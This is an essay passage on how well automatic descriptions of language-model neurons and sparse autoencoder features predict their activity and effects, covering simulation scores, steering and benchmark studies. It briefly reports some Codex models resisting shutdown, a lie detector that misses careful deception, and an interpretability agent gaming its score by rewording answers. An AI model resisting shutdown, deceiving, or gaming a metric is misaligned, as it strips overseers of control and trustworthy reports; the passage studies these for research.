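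Success on a proxy task may also fail to carry over to the real one. DeepMind's statement gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly admits to lying. The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every careful deception. The shutdown result is similarly limited. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt, so confusion explains what Gemini did but may not explain what other models do.

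Some critics think the approach will crowd out understanding. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when researchers judge interpretability tools against simpler methods on a metric, the work that scores well survives, whether or not it explained anything. The post adds that an NLA can invent the thoughts a monitor is supposed to detect. Another critic, commenting on DeepMind's statement, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be used. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and want some of the field to continue with it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

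### Why several tasks are better than one

The pragmatists' best reply to the first two objections is that a false description may help with one task by luck but is unlikely to help with many different tasks. Suppose researchers have 1,000 descriptions, of which 100 are true. A true description passes any one task 90% of the time, and a false one passes 30% of the time. After one task, 90 true descriptions and 270 false ones have passed, so a description that passed is still probably false. After five tasks, about 59 true descriptions and 2 false ones have passed every task.

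The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If all five use the same kind of text, a description whose errors don't matter for that text will pass all of them, and in the worst case the researchers still have the same 90 and 270. So the number of tasks matters less than whether a false description would fail them for different reasons.

It also matters how many candidates the researchers started with. Van Fraassen, who denied that a theory's success is a reason to believe its claims about unobservable things, compared successful theories to surviving species, since we see only the ones that haven't been eliminated. If only one of the 1,000 descriptions had been true, the five tasks would still have let through two or three false ones, so most of the descriptions that passed would probably have been false. The same risk applies when researchers search millions of features for one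 that passes their tests.

Pragmatists can also choose tasks that test understanding directly. For Nanda and colleagues, a proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention, and a correct prediction is evidence that the understanding is real. An interventionist would set the same test. This answers the complaint that pragmatists can't say why a tool worked, but it also accepts that there is a fact about why it worked. That contradicts the claim that usefulness is all there is to a good explanation. It is consistent with van Fraassen's claim about questions and with Casper's advice to distrust explanations that nobody has managed to use.

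### When simulatability is the right test

A company that wants an alarm to go off when users bring up Texas could use the idle feature described earlier, which is active whenever a text mentions Texas but has no effect on the output. The company would need to know which messages activate the feature, and simulatability is the right test of a description for that purpose, as long as the test texts resemble the messages its users send. The feature's lack of effect on the output doesn't matter for the alarm. But if the company wants to stop the model from talking about Texas, ablating the feature will do nothing, and engineers who chose it because its description had a perfect simulation score will have chosen the wrong feature.

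The purpose also determines how high a score has to be. A correlation of 0.4 may be good enough for choosing which of a million features to look at first, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but it would be much too low for the alarm. Correlation depends mainly on whether a description picks out strong activations, so an engineer whose alarm goes off at weak ones would do better to measure how many real cases the description misses.

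To use a catalogue of features safely, a reader needs to know whether each description is about the feature's inputs or its effects, which texts the researchers tested it on, and what they contrasted those texts with. A catalogue that gives each feature only one description and one score leaves this information out.

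## Does a high score show that the description fits the inputs?

Many of OpenAI's high-scoring descriptions were wrong about when the feature is active. A catalogue of features should at least get this right. The predictive view requires nothing more of a description, and the simulation score measures nothing else, so high-scoring descriptions should easily have met this standard.

A description can be too broad or too narrow. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports a test for both errors on 300 of the GPT-2 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. (The researchers counted about 1,700 such neurons, while OpenAI had announced just over 1,000.) To test whether a description was too broad, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that matched it and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words.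 To test whether it was too narrow, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string matched the description. They also checked the results by hand and removed ambiguous cases.

The descriptions tested came from the top 0.6% of OpenAI's, but the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that matched their descriptions (precision), and 50% of the strings that activated the neurons matched (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. The descriptions were informative, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, was active in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday, inactive in one about shopping on Thursday, and active in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

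Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a description that scored 0.95 was no more likely to fit than one that scored 0.8. This suggests that ranking the best descriptions by score is pointless. However, a weak correlation is less surprising when all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and the study doesn't rule out that descriptions scoring 0.8 fit better than those scoring 0.2.

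The test was harsh in some respects. It counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had mainly tried to describe strong ones. It also gave each of the 20 words equal weight, even if some are rare in real text. If a neuron described as responding to colours is inactive on "magenta", the description loses precision, but it would seldom mislead anyone about how the neuron behaves on ordinary prose. Someone who needs the description to hold on unusual text should still prefer the harsh test.

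### Why the errors don't lower the score

The same study explains how a bad description can get a good score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as active on "2000 and 2001". In OpenAI's top-and-random test, the five strongly activating excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake can show up only if one of the five random ones contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the probability is

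$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005 ,$$

or about one test in 200. In the other 199, the description can get a perfect score.

Even when the mistake does show up, the penalty is small. For a feature that is rarely active and is simply on or off, the correlation is roughly

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}} .$$

Suppose "2000" appears once in each of the five chosen excerpts and "2001" once in a random one. The simulator predicts six activations, of which five are real, so the score is $\sqrt{5/6}$, or about 0.91. On a very large random sample in which the two years were equally common, the precision would be one half and the score about 0.71. The same description can therefore score 1, 0.91 or 0.71, depending on the texts.

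In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked how common this insensitivity is by putting 18 ways of scoring a description through two tests. Both start from a correct description and a list of the inputs it applies to. One test randomly removes half the inputs from the list, as if the description were too narrow. The other adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the description were too broad. A sensible score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall by at least 0.001 in more than 90% of cases, for both real and idealised neurons.

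Only five of the 18 passed: correlation, F1, cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the averages), intersection over union (the number of inputs that both match the description and activate the feature, divided by the number that do either), and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation passed only on a uniform random sample. It failed the test with added inputs when the sample was OpenAI's mixture of top and random inputs.

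Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 tokens, and its description matches those 100 tokens and 100 others, so half of what the description picks out is wrong. The middle column below gives the description's score on each measure. The last column gives how often the score fell in Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments on real neurons when they doubled the list of inputs that the description matches.

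| Measure | Score of the half-wrong description | How often doubling the list lowered the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 54% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | usually 1 | 60% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 99.8% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 0.71 | 99.9% |

Balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI used for detection and fuzzing, hardly changes here because the description still correctly excludes 99,800 of the 99,900 inactive tokens. These figures don't apply directly to EleutherAI's test sets, which contain a much larger share of activating passages than natural text does. But random passages seldom contain near misses, and EleutherAI acknowledged in 2024 that this problem gets worse as features become more specific. It also found on inspection that its scorer recognised almost none of the wrongly marked passages in fuzzing.

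None of this counts against correlation as a formula. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose correct descriptions they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They checked how reliably each measure ranked correct neuron-description pairs above incorrect ones. Correlation on a uniform sample scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on the mixture of top and random inputs scored 0.66.

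### The same neuron in four bodies of text

Even a uniform sample comes from a particular body of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined what the most activating sentences for individual neurons had in common in BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers did this separately in four bodies of text and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Someone who used only one of the four could have found a convincing pattern, and more text from the same source would probably have confirmed it. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced the same illusion.

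Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the limited coverage of common text datasets, each of which contains only a small share of possible English sentences. Their study is old and didn't use simulation scores or sparse autoencoders. But limited coverage affects any score, because every score is computed on a particular set of texts. A simulation score of 0.9 on web pages measures how well the description fits the feature on web pages, and the fit may differ on other text.

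### Features with no simple description

In some cases a better description won't help, because the feature itself is erratic. Tian, Tian and Hu tested for this without using descriptions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They showed GPT-4.1-mini fifteen excerpts that activated a feature, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and measured what they call the feature's sensitivity, the proportion of the new texts that activated the feature. A feature that is active on passages about watermelons should also be active on a new one.

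Most features did well. The researchers examined 2,061 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2%) at 0.2 or less. Human raters judged 79% of a sample of the new texts that failed indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% for real examples, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures.

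For a feature like this, "watermelons" is too broad, and an accurate description would need a list of exceptions that may follow no pattern. One known cause of such exceptions is absorption. Because training rewards sparsity, a general mathematics feature may stay inactive on text about algebra when a narrower algebra feature is active instead. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million features compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000.

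These failure rates are modest and much lower than the 2023 results for neurons would suggest, although the two tests differ. They may be too low, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that were often inactive on a shortened excerpt. This removed 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature autoencoders, and the remaining features were probably the easier ones.

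### Better tests

Defenders of simulatability can reply that most of these faults come from sampling. The description "2000 and 2001" predicts the neuron's activity badly, and any test that includes enough cases of "2001" will give it a lower score. They can therefore argue that researchers need better texts, not a different criterion. This seems right for the inputs, and correlation's strong results on uniform samples support it. Whether researchers can obtain better texts in practice is a separate question.

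Researchers have to choose texts that are likely to reveal mistakes, because a large enough random sample would cost too much. If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", a random sample needs about 20,000 texts to include twenty that do. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, simulating that many texts one token at a time would cost about $37 per feature, and detection would cost a little over $1. For 1.5 million features, even detection would cost nearly $1.8 million.

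EleutherAI proposed taking counterexamples from texts that activate neighbouring features, whose directions are close to that of the feature under test. These texts should be similar enough to the feature's own examples to reveal a description that is too broad. But some of them may also activate the feature under test, in which case they aren't counterexamples.

Researchers can also have a language model write sentences from the description alone, then check whether those sentences activate the feature. For example, a feature might activate on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but be described as "the word 'stop'". The model will soon write about a bus stop, and the feature's failure to activate will expose the mistake. When EleutherAI tried this on 300 descriptions, a significant fraction failed to produce activating text. But the method has the opposite bias. The description "'stop'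 after 'don't'" would get a perfect score, although it misses every "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests based on generated text favour descriptions that are too specific, and advise against relying on them alone.

### Descriptions that improve through testing

Generated texts can also help write the description. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which GPT-5 proposes several descriptions of a feature, writes texts to test each one, and uses the resulting activations to keep, revise or reject it. Neuronpedia's description of one feature in the open model Qwen3-4B covered all English contractions ending in "n't". The system tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't".

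Han and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass from the same examples, for ten features in each of twelve layers across three models. They counted a generated text as a success if it reached half of the highest activation in the examples. On average over the twelve layers, the success rate rose from 30% to 59%, while the simulation score rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, the success rate nearly doubled, from 12% to 23%, but the simulation score stayed at 0.65. Ten features per layer is a small sample, but the overall pattern is consistent with the "2001" example, in that descriptions can get much better at identifying what activates a feature without a comparable gain in simulation score.

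He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a model to write descriptions from a feature's direction. The model writes six candidates for each feature, another model writes four texts from each candidate, and training teaches the first model to prefer candidates whose texts activate the feature strongly. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of the texts written from its descriptions passed the half-of-maximum test, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions. Those defaults came from GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. Descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote by the ordinary method reached 40%, so a better explainer could achieve most of the improvement without this training.

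Training on the strongest activation also encourages narrow descriptions. Neuronpedia describes one Gemma feature as active on coding syntax related to web development, but a text written from that description didn't activate it at all. The trained model's description mentions the programming language Dart, its core library and one particular file. A text containing all three produced an activation of 136, while the highest value Neuronpedia had on record was 81. The new description is closer to the truth, but the test can't show whether the feature is also active on ordinary Dart code that mentions neither the library nor the file. He and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for strong activation sacrifices some breadth.

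The trained model's advantage over the best alternative nearly disappeared on a test that also used texts written not to match the description. The researchers had a model write five matching and five non-matching texts for each feature, and counted the description as a success if the feature's average activation was higher on the matching texts. In the same layer, the trained model's descriptions succeeded for 77.3% of features, GPT-5's for 77.0% and the default ones for 62.7%. The test is easy to pass, since a description can succeed even if most of its matching texts leave the feature inactive. Even so, about a quarter of the best descriptions failed.

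### Nineteen out of fifty

People who examine automatic descriptions closely find plenty wrong with them. Parkhamchuk and Payne went through the first 50 features of an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, using descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring them. They judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and two were simply wrong, such as "short substrings" for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u". Three more were accurate but hard to read, and the other seven described inputs when the feature seemed to be mainly about the output. So only nine of the 50 failed on the question of when the feature is active. (Parkhamchuk and Payne also cite Tian and colleagues as finding poor sensitivity in the majority of interpretable features, but the proportion was about 6%.)

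They then built an agent much like SAGE, with tools for testing its hypotheses. On 27 features, they compared its descriptions with those from Delphi and from human experts, who could run their own tests on the model. On detection, Delphi's descriptions scored 85%, the agent's 81% and the experts' 58%. For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. A human expert had noticed that the feature was also active on "thus far" and "to date" and included both in a description that scored 59%.

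If the expert was right, a competent scorer should have done at least as well with the longer description. The scorer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the qualifications made its predictions worse. A test set in which nearly every example is "so far" would also not raise a description's score for covering the other phrases. This is weak evidence, because there were 27 features and the researchers themselves judged which descriptions were better. Still, it is a reason not to discard a description just because its score is low, since the scorer may be the cause.

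The agent learned to optimize for the score. In one case it ran five rounds of tests on four hypotheses, then reworded its answer 45 times without investigating further, which raised the score by about 2%. It rarely used its tool for studying a feature's effects, because studying them doesn't raise the score. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, while EleutherAI's ordinary pipeline costs less than a tenth of a cent.

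### What would settle it

The most direct way to answer this question would be to repeat the 2023 test on sparse autoencoder features, with current explainers and natural text. Researchers would take descriptions that score high on the standard tests and collect two samples of passages for each. The first would contain passages that match the description, found by searching several bodies of text. Precision would be the proportion of these that activate the feature. The second would contain passages that activate the feature, including those that activate it only weakly, and recall would be the proportion of these that match the description. Neither sample needs thousands of random texts, and because the passages are real, common words would count for more than rare ones.

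If nearly all high-scoring descriptions had precision and recall above, say, 0.9, we could trust a high score to show that a description fits the inputs, and the 2023 result would be specific to GPT-2's neurons and GPT-4's descriptions of them. If precision were near 0.64 again, scores would be useful only for discarding the worst descriptions. The evidence so far falls somewhere in between. High-scoring descriptions of modern features are usually right about the clear cases but much less reliable about where the feature stops being active.

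Someone would also have to decide what the descriptions mean. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the words "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers lasagne. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. The 2023 researchers suggest writing descriptions in a programming language instead. A less drastic solution would be to have several readers apply each description and to report how often they disagree, because a score cannot be more precise than the description.

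### High scores in a random network

A description that passes all of this and predicts the feature's activity perfectly on every text anyone tries might still describe a feature of a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They described 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Smaller models showed more of a gap, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in a single-layer network.

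A likely reason is that language is already sparse before the network processes it. Each word is rare, and each enters the network as its own fixed list of numbers. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ records which few words or properties are present, then a layer of random weights $W$ turns it into $WDz$, and an autoencoder can still find the same sparse $z$. The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues destroyed this structure by giving each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared.

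The descriptions in the random networks can be correct. If a feature is active on one particular word, then naming that word correctly describes when it is active, and the high score is justified. (Heap and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which may also have hidden some differences, since it failed Oikarinen and colleagues' test for descriptions that are too broad.) But the network is untrained, so it can't have learned to use that word for anything. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show whether training produced a feature, or whether the model's output depends on it.

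Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but in random models they didn't. The researchers therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They recommend routinely scoring a randomised copy of the model as well, to see how much of a high score could arise without training.

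## Does knowing when a feature is active tell us what it does?

An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour has to pick a feature from a catalogue that may list millions, and the catalogue usually describes only when each feature is active. Activity can't be a perfect guide to effect, because the two hypothetical Texas features had identical activity and different effects. Those features were invented, though, so they aren't evidence of how often activity fails to predict effect in real models.

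### Swapping neurons chosen by description

The second half of *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether OpenAI's descriptions could locate the neurons that matter for a task. The researchers chose a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which about 80,000 of the descriptions mention. For each concept, they wrote two tasks whose answers depended on it. For example, the model had to complete "The year after Y is" or "The capital of Canada is", convert miles into kilometres, or put a verb into the past tense.

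They used interchange interventions, which copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. One neuron seldom carries a concept alone, so they swapped groups of neurons. They ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions tied them to the concept, then swapped the top $K$ per cent. The accuracy at $K$ was the proportion of prompt pairs for which the output changed as it should. For comparison, they also ranked the neurons at random and by their real activity, which favoured neurons with high activations on words for the concept and low activations on the other words in the test prompts.

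On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones. Descriptions that mentioned numbers did better than chance, but ranking neurons by their real activity did far better on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activity accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers concluded that someone using the descriptions to decide which weights to edit might as well choose at random.

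The winning method was itself correlational, since it used only a record of when each neuron was active and involved no interventions. The experiment therefore counts against GPT-4's descriptions, but it doesn't show that knowing when a neuron is active is uninformative. Accurate descriptions of the inputs would presumably have picked out many of the same neurons, so a defender of simulatability can fairly claim the result as support.

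The support is limited, though. The activity ranking came from the test prompts themselves, which gave it information that a description written from web pages lacks. Swapping a neuron also does nothing if its activation is the same on both prompts, so a method that tends to pick neurons sensitive to the relevant words has an advantage. The ranking showed roughly where the concept was, but not what any neuron did with it. The effect was spread over hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

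### Two descriptions of one feature

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote input-side and output-side descriptions of the same features and tested both kinds on both sides. The input-side descriptions came from the texts that activated each feature most. For the output side, they used two methods. The first takes the feature's direction $d$ and computes

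$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d),$$

where $\mathrm{LayerNorm}$ is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns its last activation into a score for every possible next token. The highest and lowest entries of $w$ are the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most, ignoring anything that later layers do with it. The second method amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turned the list of tokens into a description.

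The input test compared matching and non-matching texts, a method He and colleagues later borrowed. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the subject model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then read the description and chose which of the three sets of texts fitted it. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Input-side descriptions usually did better on the input test and output-side descriptions on the output test, often by large margins (up to 15 to 30 points). For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the research group Transluce had generated several input-side descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. These descriptions did best of all on the input test, but output-side descriptions still beat them on the output test.

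Newer explainers show a similar pattern. He and colleagues ran the output test on six layers across three models. On average, 27% of generated texts activated the feature with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, compared with 41% with GPT-5's. Success on the output test rose only from 59% to 62.5%. The explainer that He and colleagues trained reached 49% on activation and 67% on the output test, although its training rewarded only activation. This is some support for the predictive view, but the explainer also receives the feature's direction, which contains information about the output that the activating texts may lack.

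Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-side and output-side descriptions of 100 sparse autoencoder features by hand, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output-side description named a broader concept, and for another 23%, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. One feature was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". If an engineer knew only when this feature was active and amplified it to get more text about business, the model would produce words about war instead.

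*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that researchers have treated successful steering as a sign that they interpreted a feature correctly. The war feature could fail this steering test even though the description of which inputs activate it is accurate.

Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence worked best. On Gemma 2, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. The gain on the input test suggests that knowing a feature's effects helps identify its inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output-side descriptions to find inputs that activate features Neuronpedia listed as never active. This worked for 62% of those features in the residual stream, the running total that the model passes from layer to layer, but for only 9% of those in the model's neuron layers.

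Paulo and colleagues grade output-side descriptions differently, by what they call intervention scoring. A scorer model reads text that the subject model wrote with the feature amplified, and text that it wrote normally. The score is the increase in the description's log-probability:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\log p(z \mid g)\Big].$$

Here $z$ is the description, $i$ is a steered continuation of the prompt $x$, and $g$ is an ordinary one. If the scorer gives the description a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the ordinary text and 1 in 50 after the steered text, that pair contributes $\ln 20$, or about 3. Strong enough steering makes any feature easy to describe, because the model repeats one word. The researchers therefore compare only interventions that shift the model's output probabilities by the same average amount.

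They applied this to features in Gemma 2 9B. They wrote one description of each feature from its inputs, which they graded by fuzzing, and another from its effects. The two sets of scores had a slight negative correlation. One feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but its input-side description had a detection score of only 0.6, so anyone who discarded features with low detection scores would lose it. This comparison across features doesn't show how far a single description can be trusted, because nobody used the input-side descriptions to predict the effects.

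### Steering by activity

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions and compared ways of recognising each concept in text with ways of making a model write about it. A judge model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero. The table gives averages over four layers in two Gemma 2 models.

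| Method | Recognising the concept (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| A direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best recognises the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
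| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Picking the feature that best recognised the concept raised recognition from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. This result is more relevant to whether activity predicts effect than the main finding, that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders. The probe was also among the worst methods at steering, even though it was among the best at recognising concepts.

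Detecting a concept in a network and adding it can require different directions. Suppose that one neuron carries a concept plus some noise, and a second carries only the same noise. The best way to detect the concept is to subtract the second neuron from the first, using the weights $(1, -1)$. But when the concept appears in a text, only the first neuron rises, so imitating it means adding $(1, 0)$. Adding $(1, -1)$ would also push the second neuron down. A sparse autoencoder uses one set of weights to determine when a feature is active and another to give the direction that researchers add when they steer the network.

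In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) suggested choosing features by their effects instead. Their output score measures how probable a feature's promoted tokens become when researchers amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,", which takes one run of the model. Their input score is the proportion of a feature's most activating tokens that it also promotes. Few features in Gemma 2 scored high on both. Features with high input scores tended to be in early layers, and those with high output scores in late layers.

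One feature with a high input score was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it a little did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature with a high output score promoted "hair", and at the right strength it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Someone might have guessed "school" from the input-side description of the first feature, but amplifying that feature would not have helped an engineer who wanted text about primary colours or primary elections.

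When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, steering scores on the AxBench concepts were 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers tested. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the 0.191 and 0.140 that *AxBench* reported. But their own rerun without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features steer badly, while the competing methods had to attempt every concept. A separate experiment, which measured how often steered text contained the promoted tokens, is more convincing. That rate roughly doubled as the threshold rose, while random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement.

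The best evidence for the predictive side came a year later. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by checking which features were active on posts with each tag. On several sites, the matched features steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but not as well as prompting. Removing Arad and colleagues' output score from the original procedure made only a modest difference, which surprised them because a feature that correlates with a tag doesn't necessarily affect the model's output.

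Choosing features by activity worked here and not in *AxBench* probably partly because *AxBench* needed a feature for every concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches from each site. They also required at least 50 posts per tag, which favours common topics. And they tuned their settings on steering results in one of the two layers they studied, so their procedure already used some information about effects, although they did not use the other layer for tuning. Their results support the limited but useful generalisation that if a feature closely tracks a common topic, amplifying it will often make the model write about that topic.

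That generalisation also fits the results of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which ranked 90 autoencoders by how well descriptions predicted their features' activity and by how well the features steered. The two rankings had a weak positive correlation of 0.30, so if you picked two autoencoders at random, the one with more predictable features was better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when the researchers selected features for their effect on the next token. The study compared whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show how well a description predicts an individual feature's effect. But it does suggest that anyone who has already measured the effects gains little from knowing that descriptions predict activity well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found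 that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour isn't the best way to steer.

### Direction, size and side effects

Before editing a model, an engineer needs to know a feature's topic and whether raising its activation makes a behaviour more or less likely. Knowing when the feature is active can mislead them about the second. For example, the feature that was active where "Austin" was the likely next word made the model less likely to say it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited road scenes by adding a pedestrian, adding a stop sign or turning a green light red, and recorded which features in a driving model responded. When they amplified those features, braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance.

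Predicting the size of a feature's effect is separate from predicting its direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied 116 features in a small GPT-2 model that was reading film reviews. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews using the features, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifiers' decisions. They then steered each feature and measured how far the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". The best estimates had a correlation of about 0.28 with the size of the shift and no reliable relationship with its direction. The raw weights of one classifier had a correlation of 0.41 with direction, but their correlation of 0.10 with size was not significant.

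How hard an engineer has to push a feature to change a model's behaviour may depend on facts that no description includes. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the smallest push needed for a fixed change in behaviour depends partly on how close the feature's direction is to its neighbours' in the autoencoder, with correlations as strong as −0.55. Researchers can calculate this closeness from the weights alone.

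Side effects are often what makes an edit unusable. In *AxBench*, pushing harder always made the model worse at following instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage". Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two kinds of problem for 300 features in each of four models. One is inconsistency. If $\Delta_j$ is the list of changes to the next-token scores in context $j$, and $\bar\Delta$ is their average over $n$ contexts, then

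$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(\Delta_j, \bar\Delta).$$

This measure equals 1 if steering always pushes the output in the same direction, and is lower if the direction varies with context. The other problem is collateral change. Duan measured it by counting how many features in a later layer changed appreciably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

The steadiness of a feature's effects and the amount of collateral change could both be partly predicted without any intervention, but not from descriptions. The useful predictors were how crowded a feature's neighbourhood was, which features tended to be active together, and which tokens a feature promoted directly. The best predictor differed from model to model. Choosing the features that looked cleanest gave steadier effects and less collateral change in GPT-2, but only less collateral change in Llama 3.1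 8B.

Existing tests of output-side descriptions do little to check whether a description captures the direction, size and side effects of a feature's influence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't distinguish concepts that a feature promotes from concepts it suppresses. Their test and the one by Paulo and colleagues both hold the strength of the intervention fixed, which makes the comparison fair but leaves the size of the effect untested. Neither test penalises a description for omitting side effects. A description could therefore pass both and still leave an engineer unsure whether to strengthen or weaken the feature, by how much, and what else would change.

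### Widening the criterion

The best response for defenders of simulatability is to require that a description let someone predict both when the feature is active and how changing its activation would affect the output. Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe causal tests this way in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, as measures of how well a description predicts the effect of an intervention, and they call simulation-style scoring "entirely correlational".

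The predictive view is compatible with this. On Hempel's account, an explanation of a feature's effects should predict those effects, and simulatability originally tested the ability to predict a model's outputs.

Unlike the narrower criterion, the wider one separates the two Texas features and requires a description of the war feature to mention war.

However, this change keeps prediction as a way of grading descriptions but gives up simulatability as the criterion. To pass, a description now has to include a causal claim, such as "amplifying this feature makes words about war more likely". The predictivist who accepts the change therefore concedes the interventionist's main point about what a description must contain, while keeping a scoring method that interventionists had no reason to reject.

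It would also be a demanding standard if researchers applied it strictly. Choosing one of three sets of texts after the model has written them is much easier than predicting the change beforehand. To predict it, someone would have to say which tokens will become more likely, by how much, and how much worse the rest of the output will get. Even predicting activations well enough to run a model on them is hard. Paulo and Belrose report mostly negative results from an earlier attempt to replace features' real activations with predicted ones.

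A mechanist would still want to know how the feature produces its effect. Suppose that two features are both active on full stops and both make a capitalised next word more likely. The first acts directly on the output, while the second acts through a later neuron that also handles titles such as "Dr." Amplifying one feature changes the output in the same way as amplifying the other, and the same is true of ablating them, so the same description passes the wider test for both. But if an engineer later ablates that neuron, only the first feature will still make a capitalised next word more likely.

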